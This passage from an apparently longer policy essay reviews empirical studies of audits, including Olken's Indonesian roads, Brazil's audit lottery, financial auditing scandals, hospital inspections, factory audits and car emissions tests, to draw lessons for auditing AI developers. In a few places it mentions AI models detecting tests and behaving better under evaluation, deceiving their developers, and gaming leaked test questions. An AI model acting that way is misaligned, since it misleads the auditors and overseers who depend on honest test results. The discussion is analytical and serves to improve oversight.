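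The audits also led project officials to give more jobs to their relatives, which the auditors didn't check. Olken suggests that officials may have replaced one form of corruption with another, although relatives might also have been more reliable workers. An AI developer could similarly neglect whatever the audit leaves out, such as the privacy of clients' questions to the legal chatbot.

Olken's data also bear on Michael Power's worry that auditors check paperwork that has little to do with real performance. In the audited villages, missing spending was 5.5 percentage points lower where the auditors' score for administration was one standard deviation better. Their score for physical construction didn't predict missing spending. Paperwork was therefore informative here, at least in a first round of audits, though it might become less so once officials learned which documents the auditors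 wanted to see.

### When the neighbours do the checking

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job. In some villages the team handed out 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings at which officials explained how they had spent the money. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent. In other villages, the team sent an anonymous comment form with each invitation and read out a summary of the answers at the meeting.

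Neither the invitations nor the comment forms reduced missing spending by a measurable amount on average. The invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because workers notice when someone else takes their pay. They had no effect on missing materials, which made up a much larger part of the budget. No single villager had much reason to measure the gravel, since everyone would share the benefit of a better road. The comment forms helped only where schools handed them out, which kept village officials from steering them towards their supporters.

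Users of AI are in a similar position. Someone going through a divorce may notice that a legal chatbot got the waiting period wrong, but can't see that the developer protects its model poorly. User complaints could therefore supplement an audit on some points, but they are unlikely to reveal problems inside the company.

### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by lottery had spent federal money. It published the findings and passed them to the media. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan used the lottery to examine whether voters responded to the findings. J-PAL's *Politicians, Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil* reports a sample of 373 municipalities.

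Ferraz and Finan compared municipalities audited before the 2004 local elections with municipalities audited afterwards where auditors reported the same level of corruption. The main difference was whether the findings were public when people voted. This separates the effect of publishing a finding from the effect of the corruption itself, which voters might have noticed anyway.

In their 2006 draft, Ferraz and Finan estimated that the audits reduced a sitting mayor's chance of re-election by about 20 per cent, and by more in municipalities with a radio station. Radio probably mattered because few voters would look for a federal audit report themselves. A summary of an AI audit on a developer's website might likewise reach few people and have little effect unless journalists, customers or campaigners explain it.

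Even if voters punish a corrupt mayor, the next one may be no more honest. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared previously audited municipalities with others. Those with a past audit had 8 per cent less corruption later and were 20 per cent more likely to face subsequent legal action. The sample included 1,949 municipalities, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*.

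Most of this fall in corruption seems to have come from politicians' fear of prosecution and other consequences besides losing an election. Avis and colleagues reached this conclusion by estimating a model of politicians' choices. It depends on the model's assumptions, but it fits the Gujarat result, where the plants most exposed to penalties cut pollution the most.

Some people have little to fear from voters or courts. In another study of the same lottery, *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found that high-level bureaucrats remained in office after an audit even when it produced strong evidence of corruption. If an AI audit traces problems to poor decisions by a developer's senior staff, publishing the report may not be enough to get them replaced.

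Brazil's auditors also had advantages that most AI auditors lack. According to Ferrali and Kim, the government recruited them on merit and sent them for only two weeks, which left local politicians little time to win them over. Earlier studies had found no sign that they manipulated their reports. The Brazilian results therefore show the effect that publishing audits can have when the auditors are already fairly trustworthy.

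### More information, or better information?

In the Gujarat audit experiment, plants' reports became much more accurate, but the amount of information didn't change, since about 70 per cent of plants filed reports under either system. The reports went to the regulator, so the experiment is not evidence that the public learned anything. The inspection experiment measured whether plants obeyed the rules and did not test transparency in any of the three senses.

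Olken's study comes closest to also measuring accuracy. The villages' accounts became more accurate, apparently because officials spent more on the roads while reporting about the same amounts. Olken cautions that this breakdown is not statistically significant. If it is right, the audits changed the spending rather than the reports, much as a developer could make an exaggerated accuracy claim true by improving its chatbot.

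Only Ferraz and Finan tested whether the public could use the auditors' findings. Voters evidently could, at least in places where they heard about them. Even there, the study measured how people voted, not how well they understood the reports. The later Brazilian study measured corruption and legal action, which are possible effects of transparency, not transparency itself.

### Can anyone recheck an AI audit?

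The Gujarat and Indonesian experiments both relied on a second measurement of known quality. In Gujarat, a backchecker repeated the auditor's measurement with the same equipment and procedure, typically about ten days later. If the auditor's readings repeatedly differed from the backchecker's, and always in the plant's favour, the likely reason was dishonesty or carelessness. In Indonesia, Olken's test roads showed how far off an honest measurement would be.

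The same approach would work for some claims about AI. A second team could ask the legal chatbot new questions about North Dakota's law and check whether its score matched the one the auditor reported, within the margin of error. The developer would have to keep a copy of the version the auditor tested, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a different score came from a bad audit or a later update.

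The promise about malicious software is harder to check. Two honest red teams may find different weaknesses because one had a better idea. If auditors earned bonuses for agreeing with the second team, as in Gujarat, they would earn the most by reporting what most teams would find, and could lose money for an unusual discovery. Rewarding auditors for finding defects planted in a test model would be safer, and the planted defects would serve the same purpose as Olken's test roads. Researchers don't yet have a second measurement of known accuracy for safety culture or for a model's tendency to deceive its developers.

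Surprise checks are also harder to arrange for generative AI. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters only on that day. They knew a backcheck might follow, but not when. A second test could surprise an AI developer in the same way, but the model could detect the test and behave better than usual.

Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, and in the year before the experiment it cut off water or electricity to about one in ten. The White House accord has no enforcement mechanism, so an honest audit might reveal a dangerous model without giving the developer much reason to fix it. Customers, courts or insurers could put some pressure on developers, but the Gujarat and Brazil studies both suggest that accurate audits work best when someone can punish the misconduct they reveal.

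Finally, there are too few developers to repeat these experiments directly. Suppose a government picked three of the accord's six signatories at random and gave them independently assigned auditors. Even if those three did better than all the others, chance would produce that result one time in 20. Randomly selecting individual claims would be more practical. If auditors tested 50 claims at each of the six companies, a second team could recheck a random 60 of the 300 results. These rechecks could show how often AI auditors wrongly report that a developer has kept its promises, although results from the same company would not be fully independent.

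## Studies of financial auditing

Financial audits are so common that researchers can study thousands at a time. But researchers can rarely assign audits at random, so most studies compare companies that made different choices or look for changes after a new law. Other differences between the companies could explain part of the results.

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts follow the accounting rules and contain no errors large enough to mislead a reader. The opinion does not cover whether the business is healthy, well run or worth investing in. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) quotes the head of one of the four largest accounting firms on the expectations gap: investors seem to want an assurance of financial health, but an audit only attests to the accuracy of the accounts, "based on information that the company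 itself provides".

### Do lenders trust audited accounts more?

US law generally doesn't require private companies to have an audit. *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Minnis, 2010) could therefore compare audited and unaudited companies, using about 26,000 yearly records from 2001 to 2008. Roughly a quarter of the companies had an audit. The rest bought a cheaper service from an accountant, either a review, which gives limited assurance, or a compilation, which gives none.

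Audited companies paid interest rates about 0.64 percentage points lower, or $6,400 less a year on $1 million of debt. The rates also followed a company's financial ratios more closely when an auditor had checked the figures, so lenders seem to have relied on them more. This reliance was justified, because profits in audited accounts predicted the next year's cash flow better. Most of that advantage came from accruals, which are estimates such as the value of sales that customers haven't paid for yet. Accruals leave more room for error and manipulation than cash does.

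However, careful managers might both keep better accounts and choose an audit. Minnis tried to separate the effect of an audit from that of careful management by using differences between states in how common audits are. Cassar (2011) reports in *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* that other researchers doubted this method, because the share of audited companies ranged from 8 to 38 per cent and probably reflected much else about a state's economy. Minnis also had no information about the type of loan, the collateral or the owner's credit history, all of which affect interest rates.

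Cassar raises a subtler problem, which is that an audit can change the interest rate Minnis calculated without changing the rate the bank charges. Minnis had no records of individual loans, and so divided each company's interest payments by its debt. For example, a company that pays $70,000 on $1 million of debt has a rate of 7 per cent. If an auditor finds $100,000 of debt missing from the accounts, the calculated rate drops to about 6.4 per cent, although the bank charges the same as before. That fall is as large as Minnis's whole result. An auditor might also find missing interest payments, which would push the calculated rate up.

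Other studies have mixed results on whether audits lower borrowing costs. Cassar cites a study by Allee and Yohn that found no link between audits and interest rates among 1,481 US companies. A Korean study by Kim and colleagues found that companies' borrowing costs fell after they went from unaudited to audited. The Korean result is more persuasive because it compares the same companies before and after, although a company may choose to have its first audit just as its prospects improve. Audits probably make lenders more confident, but how much they reduce borrowing costs is uncertain.

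Lenders can also learn about a borrower from other sources, such as tax returns, credit scores and years of dealing with the owner. Someone choosing a legal chatbot has few comparable sources, so a good audit could be more useful to that person than to a bank.

Even banks don't always ask for audits. Lisowsky, Minnis and Sutherland (2017), in *Economic Growth and Financial Statement Verification*, studied the financial statements that banks collected between 2002 and 2011. They found that during the housing boom before 2008, banks cut their collection of clean audited statements from construction firms at nearly twice the rate for other industries. Customers and investors eager for the newest AI model may not insist on audits either.

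### Choosing an audit as a signal

A company that chooses an audit shows that it is willing to have its accounts checked. If the law requires every company to have an audit, lenders can no longer tell which companies would have chosen one anyway.

Lennox and Pittman tested this idea in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, using the UK's decision to stop requiring audits of many small private companies. Lennox describes the results in ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, an article for accountants in Singapore. Of 5,139 companies that had audits in 2003, when they were compulsory, 3,440 kept them in 2004 and 1,699 dropped them.

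The companies that kept their audits received better credit ratings, even after the researchers controlled for changes in size and performance. These companies were audited in both years, so the amount of checking hadn't changed. Their ratings probably improved because rating agencies could now see that they wanted an audit. Ratings fell for the companies that dropped their audits, but these companies lost the checking and sent a bad signal at the same time, so the study can't separate the two effects.

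The signal seems useful only if outsiders can see that the company chose to be audited. In the natural experiment reported in *Real effects of the audit choice*, companies that obtained an audit increased their debt and investment when lenders could see that the audit was voluntary. The effect was stronger for companies short of finance.

These results support letting AI developers choose whether to be audited, but only fairly weakly. All six leading companies in the White House accord promised to hire auditors, so the promise doesn't help distinguish between them. Lennox also gives the main argument for making audits compulsory, that an audit benefits many people who don't pay for it. This applies strongly to AI, because the victims of malicious software written by a chatbot may never have been its customers. A developer can also be entirely willing to have an audit because it doesn't know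 about a serious defect in its model.

### Does inspecting auditors help?

The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. Brundage and colleagues model their proposed overseer of AI auditors on this board, which inspects audit firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and those with fewer at least every three years.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) examined whether the new oversight made company accounts more credible to investors. The more investors trust profit figures, the more an unexpectedly good one should raise the share price. The oversight reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year, which helped the researchers separate its effect from other changes in the market. Share prices responded more strongly to earnings news after the oversight began. Investors evidently believed the figures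 more, though this result alone doesn't establish that the figures had become more accurate.

Credible financial statements may also help firms raise financing and invest more. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Credible Financial Statements Help Firms Raise Financing and Increase Investment* (2015) summarises a study that reached this conclusion using the Board's inspections of auditors in other countries.

Inspection results are less useful to investors, because US law keeps secret which clients' audits the inspectors examined. According to *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, a working paper on the Board's website, share prices respond to inspection results only when investors can link them to a particular company. An AI overseer that published only each auditor's average record probably wouldn't help a law firm much in choosing a chatbot.

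The averages can also be hard to interpret. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a former lawyer at the Board, examines the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. The accounts in those audits may still have been right. For the four largest firms together, this share was 26 per cent in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. At Ernst & Young (EY), it fell from 37 per cent to 5 per cent in two years.

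The inspectors examined about 64 audits at each firm, and Kramer puts the odds of chance alone producing such a large fall across the four firms in one year at 1 in 14,000. Either the audits had improved a great deal or the inspections had become more lenient. Kramer suspects leniency because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the Board, had replaced nearly all the Board's members and cut its budget, but admits this is speculation. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, so the public can't tell whether the inspectors found fewer problems or some were removed from the reports.

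AI audits could have the same problem. Brundage and colleagues would let a developer correct factual errors before the auditor reports, which seems fair, but readers would need to know what changed and why. An overseer should also have an outside team repeat some of its inspections, as the engineers repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat.

### Who exposes fraud?

Dyck and colleagues studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. Of the 152 cases that the company's own management or board did not reveal, employees exposed 17 per cent, the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors about 10 per cent, and the SEC 7 per cent.

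Auditors had better access to evidence of fraud than almost anyone else, but they had little incentive to expose it. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15 per cent of those who audited a fraudulent company and didn't expose it. They found no significant evidence that whistleblowing auditors gained new clients.

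Stricter duties may have helped auditors expose fraud. A new auditing standard in October 2002 gave them more responsibility for detecting it, and their share of fraud exposures rose from 6 to 24 per cent. But this was just after several huge scandals, when auditors had other reasons to be careful.

Money seems to matter for employees as well. In the US, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person was allegedly forced out or given significantly different duties after coming forward. An AI developer's staff would face similar risks, and protecting them might uncover as much wrongdoing as hiring another auditor.

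The 10 per cent figure covers only frauds that became scandals, so it doesn't mean that auditors miss 90 per cent of all frauds. It leaves out false entries that an auditor noticed and the company corrected before publishing its accounts, frauds that managers never attempted because they expected an audit, and frauds that nobody has discovered.

### Enron, Wirecard and KPMG

The energy company Enron used partnerships to hide debts, and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved its accounts. Enron collapsed in late 2001. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* with starting the exposure. Andersen was convicted of obstruction of justice and soon collapsed too. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

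The evidence is mixed on whether Andersen was an unusually bad auditor. Dyck and colleagues cite work suggesting that its audits had been getting worse before Enron but that it did not lose market share as a result. Their later paper, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), cites comparisons in which Andersen's clients did no worse than similar companies with other auditors. If those comparisons are right, other large audit firms might have failed in the same way.

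Wirecard, a German payments company, became insolvent in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. EY had approved the company's accounts for years, and journalists at the *Financial Times* had questioned them long before the insolvency. The money was supposed to be in two Philippine banks, which said that Wirecard wasn't a customer and that the documents were forged. An auditor can avoid this kind of mistake by getting evidence directly from its source. An auditor of an AI developer, for example, might take logs from the developer's computers instead of accepting a file the developer prepared.

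At KPMG, the auditors themselves committed the fraud. *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, by McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues, reports that the Board found deficiencies in 54 per cent of the KPMG audits it inspected in 2014. KPMG then hired staff from the Board and began rewarding teams for clean inspections. From 2015 to 2017, it obtained lists of the audits the Board planned to inspect, which let teams alter those files beforehand. The scheme ended after someone inside KPMG reported it in February 2017, and prosecutors brought criminal charges in January 2018.

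KPMG's handling of its inspections was like a developer training a model on leaked test questions. The backchecks in Gujarat probably worked better because auditors didn't know which readings the engineers would repeat. The KPMG case also shows why it can be dangerous for an overseer and the firms it inspects to hire each other's staff, even when the new staff bring useful expertise.

The scandal did KPMG only limited harm in the market. McKenna and colleagues found that clients became more likely to leave KPMG if the trial had revealed that their audits were on the leaked lists, but found no such effect among its clients in general. *Is Audit Partner Identification Useful?* likewise concludes that the scandal didn't damage the firm's overall reputation. Andersen's collapse suggests that a scandal can destroy an auditor, but fear of scandal alone can't be relied on to keep AI auditors honest.

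### Why scandals give no failure rate

These cases show how audits can fail but not how often, since people remember these audits because they failed. Three failures would be alarming among 300 audits and negligible among 300,000, and an unknown number of other failures were never discovered. A list of AI models that passed an audit and later caused harm would have the same limitation.

Andersen's collapse made it possible to estimate how many frauds stay hidden. About a fifth of large listed US companies had been its clients. After Enron, new auditors, journalists and investors examined these former Andersen clients unusually closely. Dyck and colleagues compared how many existing frauds came to light at these companies and at others.

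If former Andersen clients were no more likely than other companies to commit fraud, comparing how often fraud came to light in the two groups shows how much ordinary scrutiny misses. For example, if fraud came to light at 3 per cent of the former clients but only 1 per cent of the others, ordinary scrutiny would catch at most a third of frauds, and fewer if some remained hidden even at the former clients. With the real data, estimates of the share caught ranged from 29 to 52 per cent, depending on how the researchers defined misconduct. The best estimate was 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45. It implies that about one large listed company in ten commits securities fraud in an average year, counting alleged frauds that never reached a verdict.

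Auditors exposed only about a tenth of the frauds that came to light through outsiders or employees, so they may have publicly exposed only a few percent of all frauds. This estimate is rough because the two studies define fraud differently, and it excludes any fraud that auditors stopped in private.

### Conditions that AI auditors lack

Financial auditors work within a system that took decades to build, and little of that system exists for AI yet. *2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the US Securities Laws* notes that US companies listed on a national exchange must have independent accountants certify their accounts and their internal financial controls.

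| Condition | Financial auditing in the US | AI auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Detailed accounting rules that apply to many companies | Few agreed pass marks; developers write many of the claims |
| Duty to have an audit | Yearly for listed companies | Mostly voluntary; compulsory for the largest developers in Illinois from 2028 |
| Licensing | States license accountants, with requirements for study and experience | No established licence; California plans a registry |
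| Oversight | A public board inspects auditors | Mainly proposals |
| Liability | Regulators, prosecutors and investors can pursue auditors | Largely untested |

Shared rules are probably the hardest part of financial auditing to copy. Accountants who disagree about how to record a sale can consult the same rule, but AI auditors may disagree about what counts as malicious software. Liability also depends on rules, because a court needs a standard for deciding whether an auditor was careless.

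Feedback is also clearer in financial auditing. Minnis could compare companies' profits with their cash flow a year later, but there may be no such figure for whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. A model can go a year without causing a disaster because it is safe or because nobody dangerous has tried to misuse it.

AI auditors have one advantage over accountants, since they can retest a stored copy of a model, while an accountant can't make a company repeat last year's sales. But even with detailed rules, licences and the threat of lawsuits, the four largest accounting firms lacked enough evidence for their opinions in at least a fifth of the audits that inspectors examined from 2022 to 2024. AI auditors will probably do worse at first.

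## Studies of hospital accreditation, factory audits and public inspection

Hospitals are a good place to test Michael Power's worry about audits, because inspectors look mostly at staffing, policies and procedures, while researchers can count patient deaths. Researchers have also studied what auditors write down in factories, how leniently garages test cars, and the effects of posting hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows. Like the studies of financial auditing, almost none of these studies assigned inspections at random.

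### Do accredited hospitals have better results?

A US hospital that wants payments from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, needs an outside inspection. It can let a state agency inspect it or pay a federally approved private accreditor to do so. About three quarters of hospitals use a private accreditor, mostly The Joint Commission.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. The data covered 4.2 million Medicare admissions for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery. The researchers adjusted for patients' age, poverty and other illnesses, and for each hospital's size, type and location.

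| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality, but their figures suggest that a small benefit is quite possible, though a large one looks unlikely. Among medical patients, accredited hospitals had four fewer deaths per 1,000, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from one to eight. This difference would have passed the usual test of statistical significance, but the researchers used a stricter test because they made four main comparisons.

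The study's main weakness is that the two groups of hospitals are so different. Pellegrini (2019), writing for the American College of Surgeons, noted that 93 per cent of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds. None was a major teaching hospital, and only 28 per cent had an intensive care unit, compared with 73 per cent of those accredited by The Joint Commission. Pellegrini argued that the method was biased against accredited hospitals. Large hospitals may, for example, receive sicker patients than billing records show. Lam and colleagues expected the opposite bias, because hospitals with more money are more likely to choose accreditation. The data are not enough to determine which bias is larger.

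This comparison tests whether hospitals do better under a private accreditor they pay than under a government inspector, and apparently they do about equally well. Because both groups were inspected, even a perfect version of the comparison would not show the effect of inspection itself. The choice of accreditor also seems to matter little. Lam and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths or readmissions between The Joint Commission's hospitals and those of its competitors, and *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* found few differences between The Joint Commission's hospitals and those of one rival, DNV.

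*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, was more favourable. Of the 24 studies it found of patients' outcomes, 15 reported positive effects, five reported none and none was negative overall. But several of the positive studies compared hospitals that met more of the accreditor's standards with hospitals that met fewer. In one Danish study that Lam and colleagues cite, fully accredited hospitals had lower mortality than partially accredited ones. This suggests that inspectors could tell better hospitals from worse ones, so patients might learn something from their reports, but it doesn't show that inspection improved any hospital.

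*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* followed hospitals over time and found no significant overall improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety after accreditation. Deaths in hospital may have risen. The researchers considered whether accredited hospitals had begun to receive sicker patients, but deaths from heart attacks also rose, which makes that explanation less convincing.

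There is very little randomised evidence. Flodgren and colleagues reviewed studies of external inspection for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research under strict rules. *A systematic review of hospital accreditation* reports that only two studies met the Cochrane review's standards. One was a randomised trial in 20 South African public hospitals, and the other tracked a drug-resistant infection, MRSA, in British hospitals around the time of an inspection programme. Flodgren and colleagues could not draw firm conclusions from them. Another review found 56 articles and reported a positive impact overall, but most of these were surveys of what staff, patients and others thought, and people's belief that accreditation works is weak evidence that patients do better.

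### What changes when the inspectors arrive

Inspectors from The Joint Commission visit hospitals unannounced, usually every 18 to 36 months. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) used these visits to study how hospitals behave under observation, comparing patients admitted during an inspection with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. HealthExec's *Mortality improves during surprise Joint Commission inspections* reports almost 2,000 inspections between 2008 and 2012.

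Healthcare Dive reported that 7.03 per cent of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent in other weeks. That is about one fewer death for every 550 patients. In major teaching hospitals the rate fell from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent. The adjusted fall in those hospitals was 0.38 percentage points (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74), so the true fall could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

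This design is stronger than Lam and colleagues' because it compares each hospital with itself, and the hospital doesn't choose the week of the inspection. Its main weakness is that the patients admitted during inspections may have been different, for instance if doctors postponed risky cases. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in the number of admissions or the length of stay, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

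Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, an article from Harvard Medical School, that the improvement did not seem to come from anything the inspectors were checking, such as infections caught in hospital. The researchers suggested that staff were more vigilant. Mortality then returned to its usual level.

An inspector therefore sees a better hospital than most patients do. If The Joint Commission had measured death rates only during its own visits, it would have reported 7.03 per cent, which is lower than the rate for the rest of the year, even if nobody had lied. The results also suggest that hospitals could improve with the staff and equipment they already had. Healthcare Dive reported that year-round vigilance at large teaching hospitals could cut deaths by 3,600. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections*, The Joint Commission urged hospitals to treat every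 week like an inspection week. Nobody knows whether that is achievable, because staff might get used to constant inspection.

The study can't measure whether the possibility of a surprise visit improves care all year. In Olken's Indonesian villages, most of the effect came from the threat of an audit. Hospitals face the threat of inspection in ordinary weeks too, so any such benefit would be present in both periods that Barnett and colleagues compared.

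Embedded evaluators at an AI developer could have the same effect on staff, who may investigate more safety alerts or argue harder for delaying a release when they know an outsider is reading their messages. The evaluators could check for this by comparing company records from the month before they arrived with records from their stay. If staff investigated 40 per cent of alerts before the visit and 90 per cent during it, 40 per cent would be the better estimate of the rate after the evaluators leave.

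### Who finds violations in factories

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire private firms to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Every factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare different teams' records of the same factory. They also adjusted for the year, the size of the team and other conditions.

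The average audit recorded 6.5 violations of rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. Short and colleagues estimated how that number changed with the team and the type of audit:

| Feature of the audit | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| At least one auditor had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
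| The best-trained auditor had taken one more course | 0.14 more |
| The team was all women, compared with all men | 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed, compared with all men | Nearly 0.5 more |
| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |
| It was the factory's fourth audit, compared with its first | 2.8 fewer |

The main threat to the study is that nobody knows how many violations the factories really had. The Gujarat experiment had a second measurement to show which auditors were right. This study had none, so a team that recorded more violations may have been more careful or just fussier. The fall in recorded violations by the fourth audit is also ambiguous, because a factory may have fixed its problems or learned to hide them. The way auditors were assigned seems a smaller worry. Managers told the researchers that they assigned teams by language, availability and the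 need for a qualified leader, so they probably weren't sending their strictest people to the worst factories.

The figures for gender probably partly reflect how openly people speak to male and female auditors. Auditors said that most factory workers were women, who spoke more openly to female auditors, while some male managers found it harder to open up to women. A mixed team can interview both groups, although its small lead over all-female teams could be due to chance. Auditors may still miss most of the problems that affect women in particular. ISEAL's *‘Good intentions are not enough’* cites an analysis of 235,000 violations recorded in supplier audits over three years, of which only 935, or 0.4 per cent, were specific to gender. An AI auditor who interviews only senior safety staff could likewise miss what junior engineers or contract workers know.

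Audit teams with more training in practical auditing skills, such as how to spot a manipulated payroll, recorded more violations. The effect was modest, with a team needing seven more courses on average to record one more violation. A graduate degree had no significant effect. An AI auditor might similarly gain more from learning how developers' logs can be misleading than from another general qualification.

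The effect of who pays is much smaller than the improvement in Gujarat, where payment was only one of several changes. The brands in Short and colleagues' data nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid had little chance to shop for a lenient auditor. Letting an AI developer pay for its audit may do only moderate harm if someone else makes these decisions, but this comparison across industries is rough.

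Returning auditors recorded slightly fewer violations, perhaps because they looked at the same things as last time or had become friendly with the managers. For something as complicated as an AI company, familiarity seems worth the loss of 0.3 violations. The study doesn't show whether adding new people to a returning team would be a good compromise, because it counted any team with at least one returning member as a repeat.

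An audit can record a violation without the supplier fixing it. In a separate paper on thousands of audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers improved more when they faced a greater risk of exposure and their buyers cared more about it. They also improved more when the monitoring was cooperative or the auditors were highly trained, and most when both were true. These are associations, and suppliers with demanding buyers may have had other reasons to improve.

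### Ali Enterprises and PIP

In September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Short and colleagues note that locked emergency exits and barred windows, clear violations of the standard, trapped some of the workers. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but a correct audit might have saved many of the people who couldn't get out.

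Managers can unlock an exit on the morning of an audit and lock it again that evening, so even a careful auditor might have missed the locked exits. Surprise visits would help with this. The bars on the windows are harder to remove for an audit, which suggests that the auditors missed or ignored something in plain view. Only better or more honest auditors would help with that problem.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived its certifier more thoroughly. Hundreds of thousands of women received its breast implants, many of which it had filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, had approved the company's quality system for years. It announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors came. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

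TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's system for making implants, which did not require it to examine what was inside them. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records, although they had to act if evidence suggested that a product was defective. Any of these checks might have exposed PIP's fraud. An auditor who compared the company's purchases of medical gel with the number of implants it sold would have found that it bought far too little gel. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly compare the developer's bills for computing power with the training runs it declared.

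Like the accounting scandals, the two cases show how certificates can fail and not how often.

### Garages that compete for drivers

In theory, competition between certifiers can improve disclosure, as in Lizzeri's model, or make ratings more lenient, as in Bolton and colleagues' model. Car emissions tests in New York State show the pressure towards leniency in practice. Private garages run the tests at a price the state fixes, so they can compete by passing more cars but not by charging less. A driver whose car fails is 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year, and the garage may lose repair work worth far more than the test.

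*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Overall, 7 per cent of tests ended in a fail. For each additional garage within 0.2 miles, the pass rate was 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points higher, depending on whether the researchers controlled for the area and the car's mileage, age and model. Each extra competitor therefore turned roughly one fail in 100 into a pass, and the first competitor had about three times that effect.

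The researchers had no independent measurement of exhaust emissions, so pass rates might be higher in areas with many garages because drivers there look after their cars better, or because neighbouring mechanics teach each other how to help a car pass. Several comparisons count against these explanations. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Garages with more neighbours also did not pass more luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around. Garages in their first year of testing responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones, presumably because they had customers to win.

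The test reads the car's own computer, and a mechanic can get around it by erasing the stored fault codes shortly beforehand. This also resets some of the car's self-checks, which stay incomplete until someone has driven it for a while. The most useful comparison for audit designers is between cars from 1996 to 2000, which could pass with two incomplete checks, and newer cars, which could pass with only one. Each competitor near a garage raised its pass rate by about 0.25 points for the older cars, but competition had almost no effect for the newer ones. Newer cars differ in other ways, but the tighter rule seems to have made it much harder for garages to pass cars as a favour to drivers.

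Precise criteria could limit leniency in AI audits in the same way, since a pass mark leaves an auditor much less room than a word such as "adequate". The pressure to be lenient would probably be stronger than in a garage, because an auditor would depend far more on each developer than a garage does on each driver. New audit firms, which AI will need, may be the most tempted to be lenient.

Punishing a few garages did not eliminate leniency. New York's motor vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Using data that included that year, Bennett and colleagues still found that garages were more lenient when they faced more competition.

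An honest tester can also get misleading results if a product behaves differently during the test. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes how Volkswagen installed devices that could detect when a car was probably being tested and change how it ran. Emissions data from outside the laboratory were far more reliable. AI models may also behave differently under test, whether or not their developers intend it.

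### Did restaurant grades prevent food poisoning?

In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades, based on official inspections, for restaurants to display at the door. In 2003, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, that customers had responded to the grades, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California.

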